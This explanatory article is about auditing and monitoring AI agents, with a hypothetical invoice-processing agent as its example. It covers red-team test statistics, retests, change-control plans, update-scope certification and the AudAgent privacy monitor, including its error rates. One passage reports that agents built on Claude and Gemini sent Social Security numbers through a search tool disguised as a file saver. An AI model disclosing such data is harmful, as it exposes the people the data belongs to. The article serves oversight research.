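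Using skilled attackers can partly avoid the need for so many tests. Suppose a team of testers finds a fault in 90% of unsafe agents but reports one in only 10% of acceptable agents. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the agent is acceptable rise ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence that a harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the team's success must first be measured on agents with known faults, and companies rarely report these measurements. A hundred probes that build on one another also count as only one test.

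### Expiry dates, retests and incident reports

An expiry date is the simplest remedy and works even if nobody notices a change, but it is slow. If a harmful change arrives at a random time during a 12-month certificate, the agent runs for six months on average before the certificate ends. At 10,000 invoices a day, it processes about 1.8 million in that time. AIUC-1 requires retests every three months, which cut the average to six weeks and about 450,000 invoices.

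A retest can miss rare faults. With 300 independent tests, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of invoices, but only a 3% chance of catching one that affects 1 in 10,000.

Retests triggered by particular changes can happen before the new version reaches customers, but the rules then have to specify who decides whether a change matters. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) reports that under DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying software tools, a change invalidates the approval by default, and the applicant must show that the approval is still valid. The paper recommends the same default for AI governance documents, together with a time limit that applies whether or not anything changes.

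If every small change required a full audit, developers would put off useful repairs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots, would require only targeted tests after minor changes and a new evaluation after changes to core behaviour or physical abilities. It also treats incidents and newly discovered hazards as reasons to reassess. For the procurement agent, a new invoice template might need 50 tests of that template, while a new model would require repeating the whole audit.

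Even targeted tests are impractical for companies with thousands of agents. Hsu and colleagues note that 20,000 employees at the bank BNY are building agents on a single platform. They suggest certifying the platform's controls, such as a maximum level of autonomy that its software enforces. Each agent's profile would rely on those controls, and a breach of the maximum would void every agent's profile on the platform. This saves a great deal of work, but the platform's certificate covers only containment and provides no evidence that any particular agent treats suppliers fairly.

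All triggers fail when the people responsible don't learn of the change. A model provider might update a hosted model without telling the manufacturer, and no one will order a retest each time the agent's memory grows. Shajari proposes reducing the agent's authority automatically when the evidence supporting it no longer applies. If the model's version number changed, the procurement agent's limit might drop from $10,000 to $1,000 until it passed a retest. The system would also check each payment again just before sending it, to stop any queued payment that was approved under the old limit but is above the new one. Shajari has tested the idea only with a simulated trading agent, and it works only if someone has listed the right conditions.

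Incident reports can reveal faults that every test missed, but only after the harm is done and only if someone notices. The manufacturer's accountants would probably spot an overspend within weeks. Suppliers might notice one leak in 50, so an agent that leaked once a day would run for about 50 days before the first report. A supplier that loses out because the agent favors the developer's partners may never see anything to report.

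### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulation involves a similar conflict between safety and frequent updates. A 2022 amendment to the U.S. Code allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for a device that uses AI describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects.

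*Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The approved plan lets the manufacturer retrain the system to work faster as long as its accuracy stays above set levels. A retrained version is 20% faster and statistically as accurate as the original, so the manufacturer can release it. To use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, the manufacturer must apply again because the plan doesn't mention doses.

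The plan should compare each modified version with the original device, not just the previous version, to prevent gradual decline. Ten updates to an agent that each changed 5% of its decisions could together change up to half of them, even though each update looked minor compared with the previous version. The law also lets the FDA require manufacturers to notify it when a device does not work as intended under the plan.

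The procurement agent's developer could write a similar plan for retraining the agent to read scanned invoices. The developer might promise to release the new version only if it passes the original tests for leaks and overspending and its decisions on typed invoices stay almost the same. Under a comparable rule in the EU AI Act, changes a system undergoes through learning do not require a new assessment if the provider specified them in the first one.

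*Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) tested whether updates to language models stay within such limits. Before training, the developer describes the inputs that the update should affect and publishes a hash of the description. The old and new models then process the same traffic, and an auditor counts how many decisions changed on inputs outside the description. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the method only compares the two models' decisions.

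When Usama and Qadir trained models on a subject or a new policy by a common method, only about 7–36% of the changed decisions were in the declared area. In the medical and legal updates of their two main models, 7–13% of decisions outside that area switched between right and wrong, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 percentage points. Such an update could be approved under a plan like the one for the imaging system, which sets a minimum accuracy.

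Usama and Qadir remedied this by training the new model to imitate the old one's decisions on a range of other prompts. A few hundred to a few thousand samples were then enough to certify that no more than 5% of decisions outside the declared area had changed. This method would suit the procurement agent's choice between paying and holding an invoice, but 5% is a loose limit. If 9,000 of the agent's 10,000 daily invoices were outside the area, up to 450 decisions a day could change, and the certificate would not show whether the changes were improvements.

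The method did not work for open-ended chat. Grouping requests differently changed the substance of 11–21% of an unmodified model's responses, and no update earned a certificate. An auditor therefore could not use the method to show that an update had not changed the agent's messages to suppliers, which is where leaks would occur.

The comparison with medical devices also fails because a device manufacturer controls its product and generally may not sell a significantly changed version without the FDA's permission. With the procurement agent, the model provider, the developer, the manufacturer and even the suppliers can all change something that matters, and most certificates are voluntary. A plan also can't cover changes that its author neither makes nor foresees.

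### Watching an agent's data as it works

Monitoring an agent in use can catch the effects of unplanned changes. It also provides far more evidence than a test. An agent that processes 10,000 invoices a day produces 30,000 cases in three days, all representative. But failures are hard to recognise, because real invoices don't come with correct answers to check against.

AudAgent is a monitor that checks only the promises in a privacy policy. Zheng, Chen and Hu (*AUDAGENT*, 2025; final version 2026) designed it for people whose agent software runs on their own computer and calls language models and other services over the internet.

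The first step is to turn the policy into rules. Four language models read it separately and list each type of data it mentions, how the company collects it, what for, who else receives it and how long the company keeps it. AudAgent keeps an entry if at least three of the four models agree. If each model is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, an entry with three votes out of four is right with probability

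1 / (1 + (0.2/0.8)²) ≈ 94%

Models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure is probably lower. Voting can also discard correct entries. For example, only one model identified a section on temporary chats in OpenAI's policy, so the vote would discard that entry. Such an omission is more likely to cause a false alarm than a missed violation, because AudAgent flags any sensitive data that its rules do not cover.

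While the agent works, AudAgent inspects the traffic between the user's computer, the model and outside services. It uses Presidio, an open-source Microsoft program that runs locally, to look for names, email addresses and other personal data. AudAgent records where each item came from, where it is going and how long ago the agent obtained it, then checks these facts against the rules. It treats an email address, for instance, as "contact information". It can warn the user or block the transfer.

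In one demonstration, a user added a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside services and asked an agent to complete a friend's contact details. The agent included the friend's email address in a web search, and AudAgent flagged it.

Zheng and colleagues also tested how four agents, each built on a different company's model, handled US Social Security numbers. None of the companies' privacy policies gave these numbers explicit protection. All four agents refused to enter a number into a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as one for saving files, the agents using Claude and Gemini went ahead, the one using DeepSeek first warned the user and asked for confirmation, and only the one using GPT-4o refused. Given a rule against collecting or disclosing the numbers, AudAgent blocks any agent's attempt to send one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the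 result is weak evidence about current ones, but it shows how a simple rule outside the model can make up for the model's unreliable behaviour.

The detector makes many more mistakes with ordinary personal data. Zheng and colleagues measured it on 100 samples from each of two datasets:

| Dataset | Flagged items that were correct | Sensitive items found |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, prompts for testing AI systems | 86% | 75% |
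| Presidio-research, for testing detectors | 64% | 52% |

AudAgent therefore missed between a quarter and a half of the sensitive items. The researchers prove that data passing AudAgent's checks complies with the policy, but they assume that the detector finds every sensitive item. Monitoring added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to tasks that took two to four seconds.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in use than they appear from these figures, because real leaks are rare. Suppose the procurement agent sends 10,000 messages a day, of which 10 leak supplier data. A monitor that catches 75% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages would raise about 107 alarms a day. Only seven or eight would be real, so staff might soon stop reading them.

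AudAgent would also need new rules for this job. A supplier's account number belongs in a message to the bank but not in one to a competitor, so the monitor has to identify whose number it is as well as what kind of data it is. If the developer hosted the agent, the manufacturer could not see all the traffic. A data-flow monitor also would not detect favouritism, which may involve no improper transfer.

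Monitors can also stop working without anyone noticing. *R-BED* proposes that independent testers challenge them on a schedule. For the procurement agent, a tester could plant a fake price list and check whether the monitor stops the list from leaving.

### What monitoring reveals about other people

A monitor has to read real invoices, whereas a quarterly test can use invented ones. To find leaks of supplier data, the monitor needs access to every supplier's prices and bank details and to whatever employees write to the agent. If the developer ran one monitor for all its customers, that monitor would hold competing companies' terms in one place, and an attacker who broke into it could take more data than the agent would ever have leaked.

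AudAgent limits this exposure by analysing the traffic on the user's own machine. The outside models that interpret the company's policy don't need to see the user's data. This works well for people who want to protect themselves, but it is less convincing to a supplier, who would have to trust the manufacturer not to switch the monitor off or ignore its alarms. An enclave that reads encrypted logs and releases a one-bit answer would give the supplier better evidence, as long as the logs are complete and labelled with what they cover.

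The manufacturer could also monitor fewer messages. If the agent leaked data in 100 of its 10,000 messages a day, a monitor that read a random 1% of them would have a 63% chance of catching at least one leak on the first day, assuming it recognised every leak it read. If the agent leaked only once a day, the same monitor would need 69 days to have an even chance. Sampling therefore protects suppliers' privacy and still finds leaks quickly when they are common, but to find rare leaks quickly the manufacturer has to let the monitor read nearly every message.
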